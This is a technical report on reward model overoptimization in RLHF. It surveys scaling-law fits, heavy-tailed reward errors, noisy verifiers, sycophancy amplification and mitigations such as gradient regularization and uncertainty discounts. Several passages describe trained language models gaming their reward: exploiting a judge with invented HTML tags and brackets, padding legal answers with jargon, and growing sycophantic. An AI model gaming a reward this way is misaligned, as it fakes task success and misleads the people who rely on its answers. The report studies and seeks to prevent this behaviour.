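Tracking quality with human raters throughout training would take a huge number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, whose scores served as the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They held out 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty,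 and scored the answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

The gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two simple curves fitted the gold gain:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this report uses β for the KL coefficient.) They chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The RL curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

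Setting the derivative of the RL curve to zero gives the peak:

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = e^{2(a/b - 1)}, \qquad R^* = b\,d^*.$$

Gao and colleagues plot the fitted constants without listing them, so this example uses $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$. For RL, the gold gain peaks at 0.90 when $d = 4.48$, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. For best-of-N, the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$.

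Whatever the constants, each curve has a fixed shape around its peak:

| KL relative to the peak | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the maximum gold gain, RL | 85% | 95% | 100% | 92% | 61% |
| Share of the maximum gold gain, best-of-N | 75% | 91% | 100% | 83% | 0% |

KL in these PPO runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so training for half the ideal number of steps gives about a quarter of the KL at which true quality peaks, and training for twice the ideal number gives about four times that KL. Stopping at half the ideal number would therefore lose 15% of the gain, and training for twice as many steps as ideal would lose 39%.

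With larger reward models, true quality began to fall at a higher KL. In the RL fits, one value of $a$ worked for every reward-model size, while $b$ shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. In the example, lowering $b$ from 0.2 to 0.16 moves the peak from 20 to 70 nats and raises the peak gain from 0.90 to 1.34. A KL limit that suits one reward model can therefore be far too loose or too strict for another.

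Proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training for four epochs on the same data left the gold score unchanged, while training for one epoch on four times as much data improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. The gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached, so a penalized run followed the same gold curve as an unpenalized one but stopped earlier on it. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold reward. They caution that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

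The KL at which gold reward peaks for one optimization method is a poor guide to where it peaks for another. PPO used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, and it also needed more KL to overoptimize. Some changes to a policy, such as preferring one synonym over another, add KL without affecting either reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak.

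These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold score on a single prompt can fall and then recover. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 sampled answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on gold. The best of 100 was a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on gold. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which scored 0.55 on gold.

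### The same hump in later experiments

Quality also rises and then falls in methods that have no separate reward model. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models on pairs of Reddit summaries with DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. They used seven KL coefficients and three model sizes, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. Quality rose and then fell with KL under all three losses, though less under IPO. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust. The RL curve from Gao and colleagues fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the curve's logarithm isn't needed to fit these results.

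*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories. At each step the policy wrote two stories, a judge model picked the better one, and a DPO update favored it. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. When the judge picking the stories was a 4-billion-parameter model that reasoned before answering, the policy's gold Elo rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460.

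That judge agreed with the gold labels on 83% of pairs of human-written stories, compared with 60% before it was trained. Yet the untrained judge produced a policy rated 542 at step 460, slightly better than the 501. Among the trained judges, those that reasoned were more accurate at every size, but those that answered directly produced policies with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. A smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

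### Random error wastes drift

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain overoptimization, even if the policy learns to exploit it. To see why, suppose the proxy reward is $r = g + e$, where the gold reward $g$ and the error $e$ are independent and normally distributed over the reference policy's answers, with variances $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$.

The tilting factor splits into two parts, $e^{r/\beta} = e^{g/\beta}\,e^{e/\beta}$, so the optimal policy tilts quality and error separately. As shown earlier for Gaussian rewards, each mean rises by its variance divided by β:

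$$\text{gold gain} = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\beta}, \qquad \text{proxy gain} = \frac{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}{\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

With $\sigma_g = 1$:

| Error variance | Gold gain at β = 0.5 | Proxy gain at β = 0.5 | KL at β = 0.5 | Gold gain at 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 1 |

At a fixed β, the error costs no quality at all. It makes the policy drift further and inflates the proxy reward. The cost appears when KL is fixed. Eliminating β gives

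$$\text{gold gain} = \rho\,\sigma_g \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_g}{\sqrt{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}},$$

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold reward. This is the square-root ceiling from before, multiplied by ρ. A developer who compares two reward models at the same β would see no difference in quality between an exact one and a noisy one. At the same KL, the noisy one would be clearly worse.

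But the gold reward never falls in this model, however small β becomes. Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusion by proving that, with independent normal errors, each extra point of proxy reward raises the expected gold reward by $\sigma_g^2/(\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2)$ points, which is always positive. Their measured gold scores did fall, so something other than this kind of error must have caused the drop.

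### What makes the gold reward turn

A general formula shows what is missing. Let $t = 1/\beta$, so that the optimal policy is $\pi_t \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{tr}$. Differentiating the expected gold reward gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(g, r) = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(g) + \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(g, e).$$

Gold reward rises as long as better answers tend to get higher proxy scores among the current policy's answers. It peaks when the covariance between quality and proxy score among those answers reaches zero. For it to fall, the proxy's errors must raise the scores of worse answers relative to better ones by enough to outweigh the variance in quality.

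Gold reward can rise first and fall later only if the relationship between quality and proxy score changes as the policy moves. If quality and error are jointly normal under the reference policy with covariance $c$, that relationship is constant, and the gold gain is $(\sigma_g^2 + c)/\beta$, which either keeps rising or falls from the start as $\beta$ decreases.

The four-answer example can show how drift starts to reduce true quality. Suppose the wide reward of 0, 1, 2 and 3 is the proxy, and the gold rewards of A, B, C and D are 0, 1, 2 and 1, so the proxy overrates D. The proxy still ranks most pairs correctly, and its covariance with the gold reward under the reference policy is positive, at 0.5.

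| β | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 1.50 | 0.00 |

At first the policy mostly shifts probability away from A, which scores badly under both rewards. Later it mostly shifts probability from C to D, which scores higher than C only under the proxy. The gold reward peaks at β = 1.13 and 0.37 nats, with a gain of 0.21.

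In real training, such a change most likely happens because the policy starts producing answers unlike those the reward model learned from. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the comparison data, so the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They attribute the constant $b$ mainly to such errors, which is consistent with $b$ being smaller for larger reward models.

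Direct training on preferences has a similar weakness. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate it with a dataset of two comparisons, in which answer 1 is preferred to answer 2 once and answer 2 to answer 1 once. A policy that gives each answer half the time minimizes the DPO loss. So does a policy that almost always gives answer 3, which isn't in the data, as long as the probabilities of answers 1 and 2 change by the same factor from their starting values. In a small artificial environment with a single preference pair, training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

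If growing errors cause the fall, retraining the reward model on the policy's newer answers should delay it. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their fitted curve, not from an experiment. Splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ equal parts, with a new reward model for each, would add $b\,d \ln k$ to the gold gain. In the earlier example, four rounds would raise the gain at 20 nats from 0.90 to 2.14. The estimate assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

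Heavy-tailed errors are another route to failure, and they can erase the gold gain even when they are independent of quality.

Gold reward can also fall from the start of training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports such a case in legal reasoning with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By step 45, the logged KL was only about 0.007. If that is an average per token, as in much GRPO code, a 300-token answer would have drifted about 2 nats. By the end of training, the model failed 141 of 320 test questions that it had answered correctly before, and newly answered only 4 correctly. Its answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon. Stopping this run at a KL limit could not have given a better policy than the one before training, apart from any brief improvement in the first few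 steps.

### Which behaviors grow

The covariance formula works for any measurable feature of an answer, not only quality. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply it to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Let $f(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Going from the reference to the optimal policy changes the share of agreeing answers by exactly

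$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(f,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z} \;\approx\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(f, r)}{\beta} = \frac{q(1-q)\,\Delta}{\beta},$$

where $q$ is the starting share and Δ is how much higher agreeing answers score on average. The approximation holds for large β. If 20% of answers agree at the start and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correction, the share rises to 29% at β = 1 and to 97% at β = 0.1. If the policy never agrees at the start, there is nothing to amplify.

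When β is small, the average reward gap between agreeing and other answers can wrongly predict whether sycophancy will grow, because $e^{r/\beta}$ gives most weight to the highest scores. A few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if agreeing answers score lower on average. Best-of-N follows the same pattern, but weights answers by a power of the reward's percentile instead of the exponential.

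To test this, Shapira and colleagues added users' mistaken beliefs to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling became more sycophantic as N grew, and on the others it became less so. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic overall than its supervised predecessor, but that comparison doesn't separate the two groups of prompts.

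The gap Δ comes from the comparison data, but a majority of votes for agreement isn't enough to create it. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap depends on the average log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth. The log-odds are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, so the average is slightly negative, and the reward model scores correction higher on average.

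Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy that subtracts a constant from the reward of every agreeing answer. They prove that, with the right constant, this produces the policy closest in KL to the ordinary optimum among those no more sycophantic than the reference. In the example, the constant is 0.5. They didn't train a model this way, and the method needs a reliable detector of agreement, which the policy might learn to evade.

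### Verifiers that make mistakes

Suppose the reward comes from a checker that marks each answer right or wrong, accepting correct answers at a rate TPR and wrong answers at a rate FPR. If the policy is right a fraction $p$ of the time, the covariance between correctness and reward is $p(1-p)J$, where $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows that under GRPO, accuracy rises when $J$ is positive and falls when $J$ is negative.

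They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, with no KL penalty, and randomly flipped the verdicts of a test suite. The starting model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. After two epochs, averaged over five runs:

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
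| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

High reward variance is useful only if some of it comes from differences in quality. At $J = 0$, the reward had its largest possible variance, 0.25, but the model learned almost nothing from it.

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive $J$ changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. The experiments support the claim about speed, but they can't confirm the claim about the endpoint because they stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

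The slowdown also depends on how often the policy solves the problem. In the simplest version of their theory, learning speed is proportional to $J/\sigma$, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward, because GRPO divides by σ. A checker that errs 25% of the time in both directions has $J = 0.5$. Compared with a perfect checker, it makes learning half as fast on a problem the policy solves half the time, and about a ninth as fast on one it solves 1% of the time. The slowdown is larger on the harder problem because most of the reward's variance there comes from false acceptances.

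Random flips are also the mildest kind of error. A weak test suite accepts the *same* wrong program every time, so the policy can learn to produce it. Suppose the checker accepts only eleven programs: ten correct ones that each start with a probability of 3%, and a wrong one that starts at 5%. $J$ starts at 0.93. The tilted optimum keeps the proportions among accepted programs, so accuracy rises from 30% to at most 86%. But Rad and colleagues show that the ordinary GRPO gradient eventually concentrates the policy on whichever of the equally rewarded answers was most common at the start, which here is the wrong program. Accuracy would rise at first and then fall toward zero, and $J$ would also fall as the wrong program came to make up most of the policy's mistakes.

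A KL penalty would stop the policy somewhere between the reference and that extreme. According to the same theory, the penalty can't make a checker with a negative $J$ useful, because the best available policy is then the reference.

### How far the data can take a policy

If the errors come from limited data, the KL budget should depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues work this out for a model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of the answers relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, no method can gain more than

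$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The $K$ part is the square-root ceiling. The other part follows from counting answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt, and the data contains no information about the rest. So the policy can do no better than pick the best of $2pM$ draws from a normal distribution, and the expected maximum of $n$ such draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the mean. Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the limit. Random errors in the labels change the constant but not the form.

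With $p = 0.01$, 100,000 comparisons support about 7.6 nats and a gain of 3.9σ, while a million support 9.9 nats and 4.5σ. Ten times as much data therefore supports 2.3 more nats and raises the maximum gain by 14%.

The recommendation is to let the budget $K$ grow in proportion to $\ln(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves improvement unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. This doesn't give a usable number of nats, because nobody can measure $p$ for a real dataset and the constants are loose. The theorem also doesn't predict a fall in true quality. Its proxy is the average gold reward given the data, so the extra budget is wasted but does no harm. The fall comes from real reward models, which extrapolate less conservatively than this proxy.

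For the experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons on each. On 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers apiece and recorded the highest gold gain that each proxy could reach with best-of-N. For the smallest proxy, these were the fits to ten values of $M$:

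| Form of the curve | R² |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\ln M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The data clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. It barely separates $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from $\ln M$, because the two are nearly linear in each other over this range. The fit was very slightly better with $\ln M$ for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, but better with $\sqrt{\ln M}$ for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The form still fitted even though the gold scores weren't quite normal, and even when a third of the labels were wrong.

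Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-N and exponential tilting of the sampled answers, and didn't train a policy with RL. Best-of-N with 8,192 samples can't exceed a KL divergence of about 8 nats from the reference, and it only selects from answers the reference produced. A trained policy can move much further from the reference, and can differ from it in other ways at the same KL, so the logarithmic rule for data is plausible for RL but unproven.

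### The KL of the peak and the step at which it arrives

Multiplying every reward by the same positive factor does not change the KL at which the gold reward peaks. In the example with the overrated answer D, the peak is at 0.37 nats, and the idealized update with η = 0.1 reaches it after about 9 steps. It takes 18 steps with rewards half as large and 88 with the narrow reward, but the policy at the peak is the same in all three cases.

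The same cancellation applies to any behavior during the early part of training. Its first-order change is $\mathrm{Cov}(f, r)/\beta$, and $\mathrm{SD}(r)/\beta$ is approximately $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so

$$\text{change in } f \approx \mathrm{Corr}(f, r)\;\mathrm{SD}(f)\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

A larger reward variance makes sycophancy grow faster per step, but not per unit of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Growth per unit of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ depends on the reward only through its correlation with sycophancy.

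With Adam and no KL penalty, multiplying the rewards by a constant barely changes even the step size, which depends much more on the learning rate. With a penalty, the reward scale determines whether the policy passes the peak in true quality. In the example, β = 2 stops the policy short of the peak. Multiplying the rewards by four has the same effect as lowering β to 0.5, which takes the policy well past it.

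Experiments show that policies can reach their best quality at a similar KL but at different training steps. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but later in training because it drifted less by any given step. In the DPO runs by Rafailov and colleagues, models with a weak KL constraint often reached their best quality within the first quarter of an epoch and then declined.

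Variance from reward errors affects drift differently from reward scale. In the Gaussian model, the idealized update raises gold reward by the same amount per step whether the error variance is 0 or 3, but the policy drifts four times as far in nats when it is 3. This difference would be visible in a plot of gold reward against KL but not in a plot against steps. If the extra variance comes from errors that grow with distance from the reference policy, gold reward also peaks at a lower KL.

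Differences in reward scale between prompts also affect the peak. If two prompts match the four-answer example, except that the proxy rewards on one are three times as large, then under a shared β that prompt can be past its peak while the other is still approaching it. The best average gold gain achievable with any shared β or stopping time falls from 0.21 to 0.17.

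## Extreme scores and sharp reward peaks

Two rewards with the same variance can carry very different risks. Extreme scores on rare answers barely change the variance. Variance also does not depend on whether answers with different scores differ in content, or on how much evidence supports each score.

### Enormous scores at almost no KL

Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail, a KL penalty may not protect quality, because some policies then have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL, with almost no gain in gold reward.

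Such a policy is easy to construct. Choose a high threshold $t$, and let $q$ be the tiny probability that the reference gives an answer scoring above it. Raise this probability to a larger but still small $p$, scale down the other answers to compensate, and keep the proportions within each group the same. The KL is

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\approx\; p\ln\frac{p}{q},$$

while the average reward rises by roughly $pt$ or more.

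Suppose the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for every $t$ above 1. Its variance is only 0.75, less than the wide reward's 1.25. Setting $p = t^{-0.8}$ gives:

| Threshold $t$ | Reference probability $q$ | New probability $p$ | Reward gain | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.004 | 6 | 0.057 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000016 | 24 | 0.00047 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.00000006 | 95 | 0.000003 |

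Raising the threshold $t$ makes answers that exceed it rarer, but when the reward has a heavy tail, $\ln(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the reward rises by more than the KL penalty. The gold reward hardly moves, provided it is not heavy-tailed too, because only a fraction $p$ of the answers has changed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

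With a heavy-tailed reward, $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$ is infinite at every β, however large, so the tilted optimum doesn't exist and the penalized objective has no upper limit.

The same trick requires far more KL when the reward has light tails. If rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a policy could gain 1 point by putting 0.1% of its probability on scores around 1,000, but this would take about 500 nats, while ordinary tilting achieves the same gain with half a nat. More generally, a light-tailed reward has a finite $K(t)$ for some positive $t$, and the inequality behind the square-root ceiling then limits the gain to $(\mathrm{KL} + K(t))/t$. Kwa and colleagues prove that this gain goes to zero as the KL does.

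They find a similar divide when optimization keeps only answers that score above a threshold. If quality and error are independent and both standard normal, answers scoring above 10 have an average quality of about 5. If the error has a much heavier tail than quality, an extreme score is almost certainly due to error, and the average quality of the selected answers falls back to the reference's as the threshold rises.

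Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that quality keeps rising with the score threshold if the errors depend on quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, quality is standard normal. Scores are exact for answers more than one standard deviation from average, while the others have errors with a variance of 4. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores almost all go to middling answers. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected answers approaches 1 instead of continuing to rise. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly give this limit as 0, but the better middling answers need a smaller positive error to pass, which pulls the average up to 1.

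The theorems show that such policies exist, but they don't show that training finds them. In the second row of the table, the reference policy gives a suitable answer once in 10¹⁸ samples. A training run could reach such an answer only if the policy first learned a series of less extreme answers with rising scores.

### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling-7B-alpha and one based on Pythia-1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's text both looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but showed no clear sign of being heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

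The theorem depends on answers much rarer than one in 16,000, and a sample of 16,000 gives little information about them. The paper therefore also used a gradient-guided search to look for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored about 2.24 and had a log-probability of −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 in reward. If rewards were normally distributed, tilting could gain more than five standard deviations at the same KL divergence.

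The results favor light tails, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and both models are small by current standards. If the tails are light, the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured must come from errors that depend on quality. However, Kwa and colleagues note that OpenAI's reward models could have had heavier tails than the open ones. A bounded reward would rule out the heavy-tailed failure.

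### From flat maxima to accurate rewards

A reward can also mislead a policy without extreme scores. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often occurs at sharp peaks of the reward. They propose steering training toward flat regions, where they expect the proxy reward to be more accurate.

In the proof, a maximum is flat if no weight change of length $\mathcal{E}$ or less lowers the expected reward by more than a small amount $\ell$. The proof replaces the language model with a Gaussian policy whose answers are points in a continuous space. Each answer is a mean $m$ plus random noise $Z$ with a fixed spread. Changing the weights moves $m$, so flatness in the weights also limits how much reward the policy loses when all its answers shift by up to $D$.

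Now suppose that the slope of the proxy reward changes by at most $B$ per unit of distance. The slope at $m$ is then at most

$$G = \frac{\ell}{D} + \frac{BD}{2} + B\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|.$$

Two answers form a *sharp pair* if they are within a distance δ of each other but their rewards differ by more than $K$. If $K/\delta$ is greater than $G$, at least one answer in every sharp pair lies outside a radius of $(K/\delta - G)/B$ around $m$. The chance of sampling a sharp pair is therefore at most twice the chance that the noise puts a single answer outside that radius. A flatter maximum has a smaller $\ell$, which lowers $G$ and increases the radius. The last term of $G$ remains even at a perfectly flat maximum, so the guarantee is weak for a policy with widely spread answers.

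To connect sharp pairs with error, Ackermann and colleagues assume that true quality changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Two answers within δ then differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$, so people should be fairly evenly split between them. A proxy margin above $K$ predicts a much more lopsided split. The reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's own answers must therefore exceed the true reward's by at least

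$$2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P(\text{sharp pair}).$$

If the true margin is at most 0.2, the proxy margin is at least 3, and 10% of sampled pairs are sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.032.

This is only a lower bound on the error, so removing sharp pairs eliminates one source of error but does not guarantee that the proxy is correct. A smooth error, such as a bias toward length, need not create any sharp pairs. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favor flat but incorrect maxima, though they did not observe this.

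The theory extends to language models only informally, because text is discrete, a language model is not Gaussian, and the theory needs a distance between answers. One suggestion is to measure distance between the model's internal representations, so that answers with similar meanings are close together. Even then, true quality may not vary smoothly, since changing one digit can turn a correct solution into a wrong one.

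### Gradient norm as a warning sign

Ackermann and colleagues tested the connection directly by training a Pythia-1B model to summarize Reddit posts, periodically resetting the reference policy to the current one. They estimated sharpness as the largest fall in expected reward across 32 random changes to the policy's weights, and used a gold reward model to measure the proxy reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current summaries. After each reset, the gradient norm spiked as the reward climbed. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and loss fell together.

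These movements could share a cause, such as the stage of training. The gradient is also small whenever the policy's answers all get similar scores, as in the earlier bound by Razin and colleagues, so a small norm does not prove that the reward is accurate. Ackermann and colleagues found stronger evidence by penalizing the norm during training. In a summarization experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a strong penalty reduced the proxy's loss below its value at the start of training. They did not see this with a KL penalty or reference resets.

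The method, *gradient regularization*, subtracts $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\nabla J\|^2$ from the expected reward $J$, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Differentiating this term exactly would require second derivatives, so the code estimates them from two ordinary gradients:

1. Compute the gradient $g_1$ of the loss on the current batch.
2. Move the weights by $\varepsilon g_1$, a small step that makes the loss worse, and compute a second gradient $g_2$ on the same answers.
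3. Restore the weights and update them using $g_1 + \gamma(g_2 - g_1)/\varepsilon$.

In the mathematics runs, γ and ε were both 0.001. Because they are equal, $g_1$ cancels, apart from the effect of gradient clipping, and the update uses the gradient from the worsened weights. Reusing the answers introduces some bias but keeps the added computation small. In one set of runs, the policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

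### Gradient regularization against a KL penalty

For RLHF, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward models and also judged the final answers. The share of comparisons won against reference answers was:

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
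| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

β and γ were tuned for these runs, although only two values of β and one of γ were tried for the 3B model. In three repeats of the whole pipeline at 1.5B, gradient regularization helped most when the reward model was inaccurate. With the most accurate reward model, reference resets did slightly better than gradient regularization.

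On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they compared a rule-based reward with a small judge model that scored each solution from 1 to 5. The judge knew the correct answer. Test accuracy was:

| | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
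| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy collapsed, and the gradient norm increased as the hacking began. Gradient regularization prevented most of the damage, though the 0.5B policy still ended 15 points below its counterpart trained with the rule. With gradient regularization, training with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge took 84 minutes and did about as well as training with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no regularization, which took 88 minutes.

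The rule-based reward gave up to 2 points for correctness but up to 3 for formatting, and the unregularized 0.5B policy concentrated too much on formatting. On the harder MATH problems, accuracy was 57.6% with gradient regularization and 54.8% without it. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest group of questions rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with regularization and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without it.

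The comparison between gradient regularization and the KL penalty is less reliable for mathematics than for RLHF. Ackermann and colleagues reused β = 0.05 from the RLHF experiments without tuning it, and on the rule-based task the 0.5B policy did worse with that penalty than with none. A smaller β might have closed some of the gap between the two methods. They did not tune γ for mathematics either, but they gave gradient regularization a higher learning rate, which suited it better. All the policies had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

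### Discounting uncertain scores

Flatness is an indirect sign that a score is trustworthy. A more direct approach is to estimate each score's uncertainty and lower the reward where that uncertainty is large. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive the size of this reduction from the KL-penalized objective.

Suppose that an answer's true reward is uncertain, with a normal distribution of mean μ and variance $s^2$. Imagine an adversary who can replace this distribution with a less favorable one but must pay β for each nat of KL. The problem is exponential tilting in reverse. The adversary lowers the mean by $s^2/\beta$, at a KL of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$ and therefore a price of $s^2/(2\beta)$. Adding the price back gives the answer's worst-case value:

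$$\mu - \frac{s^2}{\beta} + \frac{s^2}{2\beta} = \mu - \frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

An answer with μ = 3 and $s$ = 1 is then worth 2 at β = 0.5, but −2 at β = 0.1. An answer with a lower but more certain reward, with μ = 2 and $s$ = 0.2, is worth 1.96 at β = 0.5 and 1.8 at β = 0.1.

The adversary is a modelling choice. If μ were the average true reward given the evidence, maximizing expected reward minus the KL penalty would mean using μ with no discount. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation that turns the discount into a bonus of $s^2/(2\beta)$. A discount may still be justified because reward models extrapolate badly, so μ may be too high for unfamiliar answers. They use the same β for the policy and the adversary for simplicity, and acknowledge that the two could differ.

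The formula can fail badly when the uncertainty isn't normal. Suppose five reward models score an answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1. Their mean is 2.2 and their sample variance is 3.2. At β = 0.1, the formula gives −13.8, far below the most pessimistic model. The exact worst-case value,

$$-\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

is −0.84. It approaches the mean of the five scores when β is large and their minimum when β is small. With a heavy lower tail, it is minus infinity. Five models also give a poor estimate of $s^2$, with a typical error of 71% even for normal scores. And no formula helps unless $s^2$ is large where the proxy is actually wrong.

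### What ensembles catch and miss

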